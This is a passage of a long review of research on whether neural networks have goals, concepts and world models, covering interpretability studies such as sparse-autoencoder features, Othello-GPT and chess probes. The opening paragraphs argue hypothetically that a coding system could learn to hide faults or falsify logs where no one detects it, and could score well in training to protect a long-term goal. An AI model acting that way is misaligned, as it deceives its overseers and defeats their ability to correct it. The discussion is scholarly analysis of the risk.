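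Under the essay's definition, an agent has a goal if the simplest explanation of its behaviour, in hindsight, is that it was trying to achieve that goal. A compiled policy can meet this definition, and arguably so can a thermostat. The definition therefore conflicts with the final step of the critics' argument, from "can only react" to "cannot pursue goals over time". Barak and Edelman's argument doesn't depend on that step. A system that designs bridges has a short-term goal in their sense, but it may consider many consequences while pursuing it.

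Some readers questioned where the line was drawn. One commenter pointed out that science depends on long-term programmes, citing Hamilton's outline for a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which Perelman later completed. In a longer forum reply, another reader agreed that AI will probably have its greatest advantage in short, well-defined tasks, but disputed that short-term training would keep a system's goals short-term.

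Suppose a company judges a coding system by what happens in the first hour after it deploys the code. This rewards good code, but also code that hides faults or falsifies logs. If staff discover a falsified log weeks later and add it to the training data as something to avoid, they have extended the training horizon by weeks. The system may learn not to cheat, or it may learn to avoid only the cheating that somebody would eventually discover, which requires it to care about what happens much later. The same critic described another way a system could come to behave well in training while caring about the distant future. A system that happened to acquire a long-term goal during training would have a reason to score well, since a bad score would lead training to change the goal. Its behaviour in training could look just like that of a system that cared only about the score.

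Defenders of the essay answered that companies would notice tampering because it would cost them money. They also thought that a system that learned the short-term task directly, over many training episodes, should outperform one that had to work out each time why it should behave well. The critic conceded that the problem might not arise consistently, but replied that people might be unable to tell which systems had it.

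Both of the critic's routes are arguments about what training could select, and neither side offered an experiment. Since the essay appeared, training has changed. Schulz and Scheuber describe how language models are now also trained on many-step tasks in software environments and rewarded for the outcome of the whole episode. This weakens the essay's case that training will stay short-term, but not its point that events far in the future are hard for anyone to predict.

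## Concepts and percepts

Critics say that networks learn only percepts (clusters of inputs that resemble each other) or word statistics, rather than concepts. Testing this requires an account of what a concept is, and philosophers have not agreed on one. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) avoids this problem by looking at what having a concept enables someone to do. Someone who has the concept of a metro can tell fairly reliably which transport systems are metros, and someone who has the concept of addition can solve new sums. On this approach, having a concept is a matter of degree, since a child may add positive numbers well but make mistakes when one number is negative.

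Four conditions cover most of what people in this debate require of a concept. It should persist when the input changes form, combine freely with other concepts, and play a causal role inside the system, and the system should be able to use it as well as define it.

Constantin's example, recognising men after a 128×128 camera replaces a 64×64 one, illustrates the change of form. A programmer could shrink each new picture to the old size, but then the programmer, not the network, has matched the two formats. To have the concept, the network must contain something that responds to men in both formats.

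The philosopher Gareth Evans set out the requirement of free combination in his 1982 book *The Varieties of Reference* and called it the generality constraint. Anyone who can think that John is happy and that Mary is tall must also be able to think that Mary is happy and that John is tall. A system with one detector for red squares and another for blue circles fails the constraint if nothing in it responds to a blue square.

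People who can define a haiku can usually also recognise and write one, and the condition about use is that a system with the concept should be able to do the same.

Freiesleben sets two causal conditions for part of a network to represent a concept. The part must become active when the network receives instances of the concept, and removing or altering it must change what the network can do with the concept.

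### Two kinds of computation

Freely combining concepts is of little use unless the system can also compute with the combinations. In *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2023) distinguishes two kinds of computation. A *content-specific* step gives good results only because of what its particular input and output represent. For example, a system might go straight from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks". This step is reliable because dogs bark, but it doesn't help the system draw conclusions about parrots. A *non-content-specific* step works the same way whatever the representations are about. It leads from "all sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" to "Abe flies", and the same step would apply to premises about skittish meerkats.

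The difference matters most when there are many possible combinations. If a system has to draw conclusions about 1,000 kinds of animal and 1,000 properties, it may need up to a million content-specific links, one for each pair. A general procedure can handle any pair, including pairs that have never occurred together, but it is slower, and the system has to find the few relevant representations among all those it could combine. Shea argues that human concepts are so useful because the same representation takes part in both kinds of computation. Certain shapes and colours automatically activate the concept *cat*, and a person can also use it in any inference.

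This suggests a sharper version of the critics' claim, that networks use their representations only in content-specific steps. Shea thinks this is roughly true of a basic image classifier, in which each shape is detected from its own particular arrangement of edges. But he treats the claim about networks in general as an empirical one, and some of his evidence counts against it. One network with an added memory learned to identify which character played a given role in a story, even when the right answer went against the correlations in its training. In transformers, the type of network behind most language models, some components specialise in fairly general tasks, such as tracking which words refer to the same thing.

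### Early results

The "sentiment neuron" that Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2017, in a network trained on Amazon reviews, meets the causal condition. When they fixed this one unit, out of 4,096, at a high value during text generation, the network produced favourable reviews, and when they fixed it at a low value, it produced unfavourable ones. They did not test whether the unit would also respond to praise in French.

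In 2018 David Bau and colleagues intervened in a similar way on a network that generates pictures. Switching off certain units removed the trees from a scene and left most of the rest unchanged. Switching on the units for doors added doors to buildings, but hardly ever to the sky. This restriction makes the pictures more realistic, but it also means the network falls short of Evans's constraint, because a person can easily imagine a door in the sky.

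Freiesleben doubts that single units represent human concepts. The units that researchers pick out often respond only weakly to the concept and do not share its functional role. He still thinks that whole networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones. A network could represent a concept as a pattern across many units, and later research looks for such patterns.

### How researchers find a feature

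Most units in a language model respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has units, so each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, shared among many units. Researchers call such directions *features*. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained a second, smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder, to look for features in Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized language model.

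The autoencoder takes the model's activations x at one layer and computes a strength for each feature:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

ReLU sets negative values to zero, so a feature is either off or on to some degree. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the activations by adding up the feature directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training minimises |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)|dᵢ|. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a given token, and these accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

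The autoencoder learns features without labels, and the researchers label a feature afterwards by reading the texts on which it is most active. For one feature, nearly all of these texts mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. To check whether the bridge is reliably present when the feature is active, they had another language model rate about 1,000 examples. They also checked whether changing the feature changes the output in a relevant way. When they set it to ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

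A feature's readable label can still mislead. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a response posted online, points out that most activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature are unrelated to the bridge. Only the strongest activations fit the label. Templeton and colleagues also describe weaker activations on similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions. A cluster of things that resemble the Golden Gate Bridge to varying degrees is close to the definition of a percept.

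The model never reaches ten times the maximum by itself, so the intervention shows that this direction can affect the output, but not that the model normally relies on it to answer questions about the bridge. The autoencoder's designers also built it to favour sparse descriptions. Its features leave up to a third of the variance unexplained, and some of the model's concepts may lie in that part.

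### Features across languages and images

Anthropic reports that the bridge feature responds to discussions of the bridge in Japanese, Chinese and Greek. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although Templeton and colleagues trained the autoencoder only on activations from text. Similar spellings could not explain why the feature responds to such different inputs.

The cleanest evidence comes from *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a summary of Anthropic's research from 2025. Researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time and led to a feature for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. In *On the Biology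 of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" found using an English prompt, and the model gave the opposite of "hot" in whichever language it was using.

Features could overlap between languages for reasons other than shared meaning, such as tracking only the position in a text. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, checked this with paired paragraphs in English and French. They measured overlap as the number of features active in both versions of a sentence divided by the number active in either. The last sentences overlapped more than the first ones, which is expected if the model builds a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes more of the text. For unrelated sentences, the last ones overlapped less than the first. They describe the result as preliminary.

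Other groups have found shared features in other models. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) located features for grammatical concepts in two models with about eight billion weights each, Llama-3-8B and Aya-3-8B, and confirmed that they affect what the models write. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained models on different mixtures of languages and found highly similar features across languages, with separate machinery for turning them into words. This division is supported by a mistake models sometimes make, slipping into another language in the middle of an answer. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* traces the mistake to a process that represents meaning across languages overpowering the one that keeps to the target language. This would be hard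 to explain if models had only a separate set of word statistics for each language.

These findings count strongly against the claim that networks have only percepts. A shared feature links English and French in a way that Constantin thought nobody knew how to link her two cameras, and no programmer specified which words should match. However, the models had seen all these languages in training, probably along with many translations, so the experiments show only that training can merge formats that are in the training data. Constantin's second camera is new, and a concept should ideally carry over to it too.

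Invented languages come closer to such a test. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) gave models tasks in invented languages and argues that the models abstract through meaning. In one translation task, the median similarity scores were 0.73 for Qwen, 0.65 for GPT-4o and 0.40 for OLMo, compared with zero for random strings. But random strings are a weak baseline, and a model could beat them while relying heavily on surface matching.

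### Defining a concept and misapplying it

None of this interpretability work tests whether a model can apply the concepts it can define. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that models often cannot. Its argument starts with exams, which can test a person's understanding of a concept with a tiny fraction of the possible questions because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every example wrong in the same way, so a few questions will expose the mistake.

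"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an interpretation of a concept as a function that classifies uses of the concept as valid or invalid. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions that a person would answer correctly only if their interpretation were correct everywhere. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the villages that were supposedly only façades, if it answers the keystone questions correctly but departs from the correct interpretation elsewhere. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, produced lines that did not rhyme, and then recognised that they did not.

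For the main experiment, the researchers chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and used the definition of each as its keystone. Seven models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked the models to classify examples, generate examples under certain constraints, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit the concept. For the classification task, economics PhD students wrote the game theory cases, and behavioural scientists judged the bias cases, which came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

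The paper reports overall "potemkin rates" of 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The classifying rate is twice the error rate, so that guessing would score 1. In a separate test, the researchers asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept and later asked it whether its own output was an example. They doubled those scores too, but the table gives the figures without the doubling.

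| Model | Wrong when classifying | Wrong when generating | Wrong when editing | Disagreed with its own example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% | 10% |
| Claude-3.5 | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Gemini-2.0 | 27% | 41% | 43% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 7% |

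*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a reply posted online, argues that the doubling makes the numbers look worse than they are. That is fair for classification, but the reply also halves the figures for generating and editing, which the paper had not doubled. Its more serious objection is that students often memorise definitions without being able to apply them, so a correct definition may not be a keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they did not give people the same tasks, so we can't tell how much of the gap is peculiar to machines. Even so, the reply accepts the results as some evidence that language models generalise badly.

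Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated the objection that giving a definition is too easy a test. They simulated stricter keystones, which also required several correct classifications, and found that passing them made a model only modestly more likely to answer ten further questions correctly. If that means getting all ten right, the standard is demanding, since a model that is right 90% of the time would get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

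The paper also describes an automatic method. A model answers a question from a standard benchmark, writes related questions, answers those, and then grades its own answers. In one case Claude correctly answered a question about second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people, where one person's father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather. It correctly answered that they would be third cousins, then marked that answer wrong. Such disagreements occurred in about 31% of cases across nine models. The paper calls this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because each disagreement means that either the answer or the grade is wrong, and the method can miss cases where both are wrong. But it is a lower bound on *conceptual* misunderstanding only if every mistake is conceptual, and a slip in counting generations could also produce a disagreement.

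No one seems to have repeated the study on models from 2026, but *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports related tests, which compare how well models judge individual items with how well they list all the acceptable ones. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.93 and 0.96 at judging on one type of problem. GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower at listing and Opus 0.08 lower, and both had a large gap on code. In a further test, GPT-5.1's listing score rose from 0.67 to 0.98, and its gap almost disappeared.

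*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) examines concepts such as knowing and believing. On short stories about people who lack some information, a Llama model identified the characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but applied this information correctly only 27.5% of the time, for instance when predicting what a character would do. The gap was much smaller on a second set of stories, and on a third, one model did better on the applied questions. The researchers also recovered part of the lost performance. The gap between stating and using these concepts remains, but its size depends heavily on the task and on how the question is asked.

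### An example: Texas

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the beginning of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it completed the sentence with "Austin". They traced the features active as it produced this answer and found a group for Texas, although the word was not in the prompt. This representation of Texas can illustrate all four conditions.

The best evidence about the Texas concept concerns its causal role. Suppressing the features for Dallas weakened those for Texas but not those that prepare the model to name a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". A shortcut also led from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas, so the answer depended only partly on the Texas concept. These are selected successes, since the tracing method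 gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

The evidence is mixed on whether a model can still use a concept when the form of the input changes. The features identified Texas from the name of a city, which takes more than recognising a word. But *Bridging the Language Gap* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that language models often fail at chained questions like the one about Texas in languages with less training data. The parts of the network that should pass information along the chain do not deliver it to the right place. Retraining only those parts improved performance significantly. A model may therefore have a representation of Texas that it can use when asked in English but cannot access properly when asked in, say, Swahili.

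The model's ability to combine concepts freely is also limited. The process that finds a capital still worked when the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for other places, but they sometimes had to inject the new features more strongly when the place was not a US state. Evans would not accept a concept of "capital" that combines more easily with some places than with others. Shea's distinction raises a further doubt. No general rule leads from Texas to Austin, so the last step has to be content-specific, a stored fact about one state. A better test of general computation would be to invent a state, mention its capital in the prompt, and see whether the same features produce the right answer.

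The experiment hardly tests whether a model can use the concept of Texas. Naming the capital is one use, but someone who has the concept can also plan a drive from Louisiana to New Mexico that avoids Texas, or work out that a new Texan law applies in Dallas. A model might describe Texas perfectly and still plan a route through Houston when asked to avoid the state. Testing for this would take an experiment like the one on potemkin understanding, with people doing the same tasks for comparison.

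### Missing concepts and different ones

The abstract of a talk, *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), argues that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence. Whether this means they lack concepts depends partly on what understanding is. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) compares two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls. One looks up the answer in a table of past observations and is right on 83% of the questions. The other uses d = ½gt², which ignores air resistance, and is right on 76%. The first system understands falling better if understanding consists in performance, while the second does if understanding consists in having the right internal structure.

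Unusual mistakes have at least three possible explanations. The system may lack the concept, have a different one, or have the right one and sometimes fail to use it. A different concept should produce consistent mistakes, as with the person who miscounts the syllables of a haiku. The image networks Freiesleben discusses, which classify by textures people never use, seem to be an example. If the system has the right concept but sometimes fails to use it, changing the prompt or allowing more reasoning should help, as it partly did with the stories about mental states.

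GPT-4o looks bad by this standard because it disagreed with its own examples about a third of the time, which suggests that it had no stable concept for some of the 32 terms. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, was wrong on 39% of the constrained examples it generated but disagreed with itself only 2% of the time. It can't have done this by approving everything, because half the test could be non-examples. It may have consistently applied a slightly different concept, though the examples it chose may also have been easier.

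Unstable concepts are a much bigger problem than concepts that differ from ours if a network is to do more than react. Someone who believes that whales are fish can still plan a trip to see whales. But a system that classifies the same outcome one way when planning and another way when checking the result cannot tell whether its plan worked.

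## Evidence that networks track the state of a world

A network could have a good concept of a chess knight without keeping a record of where the knights are. Acting to bring about a future result usually requires a record of the current situation that is updated as the situation changes. The best evidence that networks keep such a record comes from board games, where researchers know the true state of the world after every move.

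### What would count as a world model

The weak sense of "world model" requires only a readable record of the world's state. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* makes this precise, with a robot vacuum cleaner as its example. A camera α turns a state of the living room, w, into an image. The first part of the network, f₁, turns the image into activations. A floor plan marked with the robot's position, φ(w), is a much simpler description of the same room. The network contains this floor plan if there is a simple function g for which

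g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

holds, at least approximately, whatever the state of the room. The function g is the probe. It has to be simple, and is usually linear, because a complicated g could work out the robot's position without much help from the network.

Trivial cases can satisfy this equation, so the definition adds conditions. If an equally simple function could read the floor plan straight from the image, the network has not *learned* it. If the network's task is to output the floor plan, we would expect to find one inside, so the model is not *emergent*. The model is *causal* only if changing it changes what the network does. A program could predict every tic-tac-toe board perfectly without a model of the game, by looking up the list of moves in a table.

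A world model in the strong sense also represents how actions change the state of the world, and a probe alone can't show that a network has one. Researchers would need to intervene on the representation to show that the network uses it. They would also need to show that the network correctly predicts the results of different actions, succeeds in situations its training did not cover, and gives answers that are consistent with each other, which some otherwise impressive networks fail to do.

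### Othello-GPT

In Othello, the game behind Ng's remark about understanding, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc may change colour several times, so a list of moves does not directly show who owns which square.

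In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from Othello games. Its vocabulary has 60 "words", one for each square except the four in the centre, which hold discs from the start. The researchers did not give it the rules or any information about the board, such as that C4 is next to B4. The main training set contained 20 million games of random legal moves, so the network could learn which moves were legal but not which were good. In new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A version trained on a much smaller set of about 140,000 championship games had an error rate of 5.17%.

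To test whether the network was repeating memorised games, Li and colleagues retrained it without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was still only 0.02% on sequences that were not in its training data.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, not much better than their 27–29% error rate on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the network's best layer.

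But a probe with a hidden layer is a small neural network, so it might have learned to compute the board from traces of the moves. To test this, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the untrained network's activations, which also contain such traces. This probe's error rate never fell below 25%, so it could not accurately reconstruct the board from just any traces of the moves. The trained network might still have stored the moves in a form that made the board easier to compute, with the probe completing the computation.

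### Flipping a disc inside the network

An intervention gets around most of this problem. Li and colleagues took an unfinished game and let the probe read the board. They picked one square, say E6 with a white disc on it, and adjusted the activations x in small steps until the probe read that disc as black:

x ← x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L measures the gap between the probe's reading and the altered board, and α sets the size of each step. The researchers did not change the weights or the list of moves. They had to repeat the edit over several layers, because later layers could restore the original colour from information the first edit had not changed. Then they compared the moves the network ranked highest with the moves legal on the altered board.

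They counted an error for each legal move the network left out and each illegal move it included. Across 1,000 positions, the unedited network averaged 2.68 errors per position, judged by the altered board. The edit reduced this to 0.12. For another 1,000 positions that no legal game could have produced, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The training data contained no examples of what to play on an impossible board, so the network can't have been recalling what usually came next.

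Editing the board encoded in Othello-GPT's activations changed its moves in the way the rules of Othello require. This is much better evidence than an accurate probe, because later layers may ignore much of what a probe can read from the 512 numbers that make up each layer's activations. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* describes a hypothetical network that holds a world model in one part of its activations but computes its output only from the other part. A probe would read the world model perfectly, but editing it would not change the output.

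### "Mine" and "yours"

Linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify each square as "black", "white" or "empty". Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network but labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player whose turn it was. This change raised a linear probe's accuracy from about 75% to 99.6%. In hindsight, the new labels suit the game because the rules are the same for both players, so a network that tracks ownership instead of colour can use one procedure for both.

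The discovery made the intervention much simpler. Each square has one direction in activation space for "mine", another for "yours" and another for "empty". The researchers added a square's "mine" direction to give an opponent's disc to the player whose turn it is, and errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 per position. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, and errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02. A linear probe is too simple to work out which discs a move captures, so it is hard to argue that the probe was computing the board instead of the network.

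The first linear probes found no simple record of the board, but the network did have one, in terms that researchers had not thought to try. When a probe finds nothing, the network may lack the information, or the researchers may have looked for it in the wrong form.

Nanda and colleagues also found directions for the discs that the latest move had flipped. Subtracting one of these directions made the network choose next moves roughly as if that disc had not flipped, cutting errors from 1.69 to 0.49. This is the closest Othello-GPT comes to representing what an action does, but it represents a move already made, not one the network might make. The board record also doesn't fully explain how the network finds legal moves. Late in the game, the network often settles on them at an earlier layer than it does the complete board, probably by using shortcuts.

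The Othello result holds across several networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama and Qwen. They recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy using an unsupervised method, and found that the models had learned very similar board features.

### Chess games between people

Othello-GPT learned from millions of random games in a small, closed world, and most text is very different. The techniques that worked well on this model gave poor results on the version trained on human games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that there had been too few human games. He trained language models on 16 million chess games that people had played online, 120 times as many games as in the larger of the two Othello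 championship collections. The models received each game as plain text, one character at a time.

The larger model made legal moves 99.8% of the time. Linear probes identified which of 13 possible contents a square had with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for the same model with random weights. The accuracy with random weights is high partly because many squares are empty for much of a game, so a probe's accuracy means little without a control.

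For the intervention, Karvonen found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the direction for that piece on that square. Without this edit, 40.5% of the model's moves would have been legal on a board with the piece missing, and most of the illegal ones moved the missing piece. With the edit, 92% were legal. The edit was cruder than the ones in Othello, and in one example it also made the positions of other pawns less distinct. Either the chess model represents the board less cleanly, or the editing method is less precise.

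Real games also depend on the players' skill, which the board does not show. A probe could distinguish strong players (rated above 2050) from weak ones (rated below 1550) with 90.5% accuracy, against 69.3% for the random model, although the text contained only the moves. Karvonen then computed a direction for skill by subtracting the average activations in weak players' games from the average in strong players' games. When the model played a chess program from positions reached by 20 random moves, adding this direction raised its win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. One possible explanation is that random openings look like weak play, so the model had been predicting weak moves. If so, it tracked the position better than its play suggested.

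### Maps of places and dates

Language models allow a test outside games with fixed rules, such as chess. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a representation of real-world geography inside Llama-2, a family of language models trained on ordinary text. They gave the models the names of nearly 40,000 places, recorded the activations at the end of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from these activations.

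For the largest model, the probe accounted for 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world and 86% for places in the United States. It accounted for only 36% for places in New York City, many of which are obscure. Similar probes accounted for 84% of the variation in when historical figures died and 75% in when news headlines appeared.

A probe could supply such a map itself, even if the model represented only which country each place is in and not where any country lies. Trained on coordinates, the probe could learn each country's location and put every French town in the middle of France. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without any places from one country, then used them to locate that country's places. They scored each prediction by the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to the true location than the prediction itself, so a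 perfect probe would score 0 and a random one 0.5. The average error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out of training. When a New York borough was left out instead, the error rose from 0.26 to 0.43, not far from chance.

The probe tended to place the missing countries in roughly the right direction but not in the right place. The researchers call this weak evidence that the model contains spatial features of its own, which the probe converts to latitude and longitude. They acknowledge that a hierarchy of regions, each with its own yes-or-no feature, could produce the same result.

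Even if the map is real, the model may not have had to do much to get it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* points out that tables of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map of the world, so the model's map may not count as learned. This makes the result weak evidence against critics who say that language models have only the statistics of words, though if those statistics include a map, they contain more than "only" implies. The map is also static knowledge, since cities don't move, and the researchers themselves say that it isn't a causal model of a changing world.

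### Predicting what an act will do

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model can predict the result of an action, which none of the experiments above did. It used environments in which an agent types an action and receives a description of what happens. ALFWorld simulates household chores, SciWorld simple science experiments, TextWorld text adventures, WebShop an online shop, and StableToolBench calls to software tools. The language model took the place of the environment. Given the history and the latest action, it predicted the environment's response and whether the agent had completed its task.

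The researchers tested existing chatbots with a few examples in the prompt. They then trained two small models on recorded interactions, using 40,000 episodes for each of the first three environments and more for the others. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched exactly.

| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, after training | Success ratio for replayed actions |
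|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 56.7% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 48.9% | not tested |

The last column concerns long sequences, where small mistakes could add up. Agents acted in a world simulated by the trained Qwen model, and the researchers then replayed those actions in the real environment. The column shows the success rate of the replayed actions divided by the agents' success rate when they acted in the real environment from the start. In ALFWorld, agents succeeded 61.5% of the time in the real environment and 59.2% of the time with replayed actions. In WebShop, the rates were 30.2% and 20.1%. Part of the WebShop gap was probably unavoidable, because knowing how shops work doesn't tell anyone which products a particular search will return. Exact matching understates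 performance where a correct answer can take many forms. Measured by word overlap instead, the trained model scored 79% on StableToolBench.

These results are evidence against Sutton's statement that language models can't predict what will happen. In a small household world, a language model with seven billion weights almost always correctly predicted the result of an action. It had learned to compute the next state from the current state and an action, which LeCun and Alaswad's group say is needed for planning. The existing chatbots did moderately well without special training.

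This evidence has limits, however. The small models were trained on exactly this task, so their knowledge of transitions was not emergent. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, they also received a full description of the starting state, which can include things an agent would not know, such as what is inside a closed drawer. The experiment also separated the model that predicts from the agent that acts. Agents benefited from using the predictions to check risky actions in advance, but a model that predicts well when asked may not make such predictions when choosing its own actions.

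LeCun objects that language models predict tokens and not states of the world. In *From Tokens to States*, Dubois (2026) replies that this confuses what a model outputs with what it represents, since Othello-GPT outputs moves but represents the board in its activations. Dubois is right that a model that predicts tokens can still represent states. Dubois also makes the bolder claim that every language model is formally a world model, whose state is the text so far and whose only action is to add a token. Under that definition, the next state is the old text plus the added token. Predicting it takes no knowledge of the world, so this isn't the kind of world model LeCun says is missing. Dubois agrees with LeCun that current language models can't plan over predicted states with corrections from the environment.

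### Readable but unused

Othello-GPT was trained in only one world, but an agent in a new office or an unfamiliar piece of software has to build its record of that world from what it has just observed. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested whether language models can do this. They assigned unrelated words to the squares of a grid, took a random walk across it, and gave the model the words in the order visited, which was its only information about which words were neighbours.

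As the walk went on, the activations for neighbouring words became more alike. A standard measure of this is

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ |hᵢ − hⱼ|² / Σ |hᵢ − hⱼ|²

where hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. E falls as neighbours move closer together relative to other pairs. By this measure, and by the correlation between distances in the model and on the grid, the models built a map.

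The models then mostly failed to use the map. The researchers added examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two squares below, and asked the models to apply it to a new word. Open models got about 40% right at best. Some scored above 75% when the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, so they could learn the rule when they had the map in writing. Models struggled even to continue the walk when a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer, although the map was just as good. Lepori and colleagues call a representation *inert* if a probe can read it but it plays no causal role in the response, and *deployable* if it does. Leading models that reason in writing before they answer did somewhat better, but not reliably.

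In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (September 2026), Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues made the maps more useful by showing the model demonstrations before the question. The model had to find the fruit two steps to the right of a given one on a grid of fruit names. It saw up to 32 complete demonstrations, each with its own walk, task and answer. Each demonstration arranged the fruits differently, so the model couldn't copy a location from one to another. Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations, and demonstrations on grids of a different shape also helped.

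Probes identified which fruits were neighbours about equally well with or without the demonstrations, so the demonstrations had not improved the map. To find out whether they had changed how the model used it, the researchers erased the directions that contained the map and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. They compared this with the drop from erasing an equal number of unrelated directions. The extra drop from erasing the map was larger when the model had seen demonstrations. The map had also moved to different directions in the space of activations, perhaps ones that later layers read more easily.

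Matsutani and colleagues say that the network still uses the map only partly, and that this use explains only some of the improvement, because demonstrations can also teach shortcuts such as ruling out unlikely answers. As in the Othello experiments, the map showed the layout of a world but not how actions change it.

So the same model can have an equally readable map in two situations but rely on it more in one of them, and an intervention with one kind of prompt may not show what happens with another. If a map has no effect on what a system does, then with respect to that map the system is as reactive as one that has no map.

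### Tracking states and understanding them

*Beyond World Models* argues that even a network that tracks states accurately and uses them might not have human-like understanding. It borrows an example from Douglas Hofstadter, a computer made of falling dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. To test 641, someone lines up 641 dominoes at the start and pushes the first. Dominoes fall along one branch if the machine finds a divisor and along another if it doesn't. Someone who tracks every domino can explain why a certain domino on the divisor branch stays standing by saying that its neighbours never fell. A better explanation is that 641 is prime, but a list of standing and fallen dominoes doesn't contain that fact.

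The paper makes a similar point about proofs, following the mathematician Henri Poincaré. Checking that each step is valid is different from seeing why the steps come in that order. Many mathematicians can easily verify Don Zagier's one-sentence proof about which primes are sums of two squares, but struggle to understand it. In physics, someone can picture electrons jumping between the orbits of Bohr's atom without knowing that Bohr introduced the jumps to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies. According to the philosopher Karl Popper, that person doesn't understand the theory as a solution to a problem.

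A conference reviewer of *Beyond World Models* called the argument circular, because it defines world models too narrowly to include facts like primality and then faults them for leaving such facts out. The authors replied that if a world model may contain any abstraction, anything can count as one and nobody could show that a network lacks one. The reply holds for the vague claim that a network has some world model, but specific claims remain testable. Researchers could look for a direction in a network's activations that separates primes from other numbers, including numbers not used to find it, and check whether editing the activations along that direction changes which branch the network predicts will fall.

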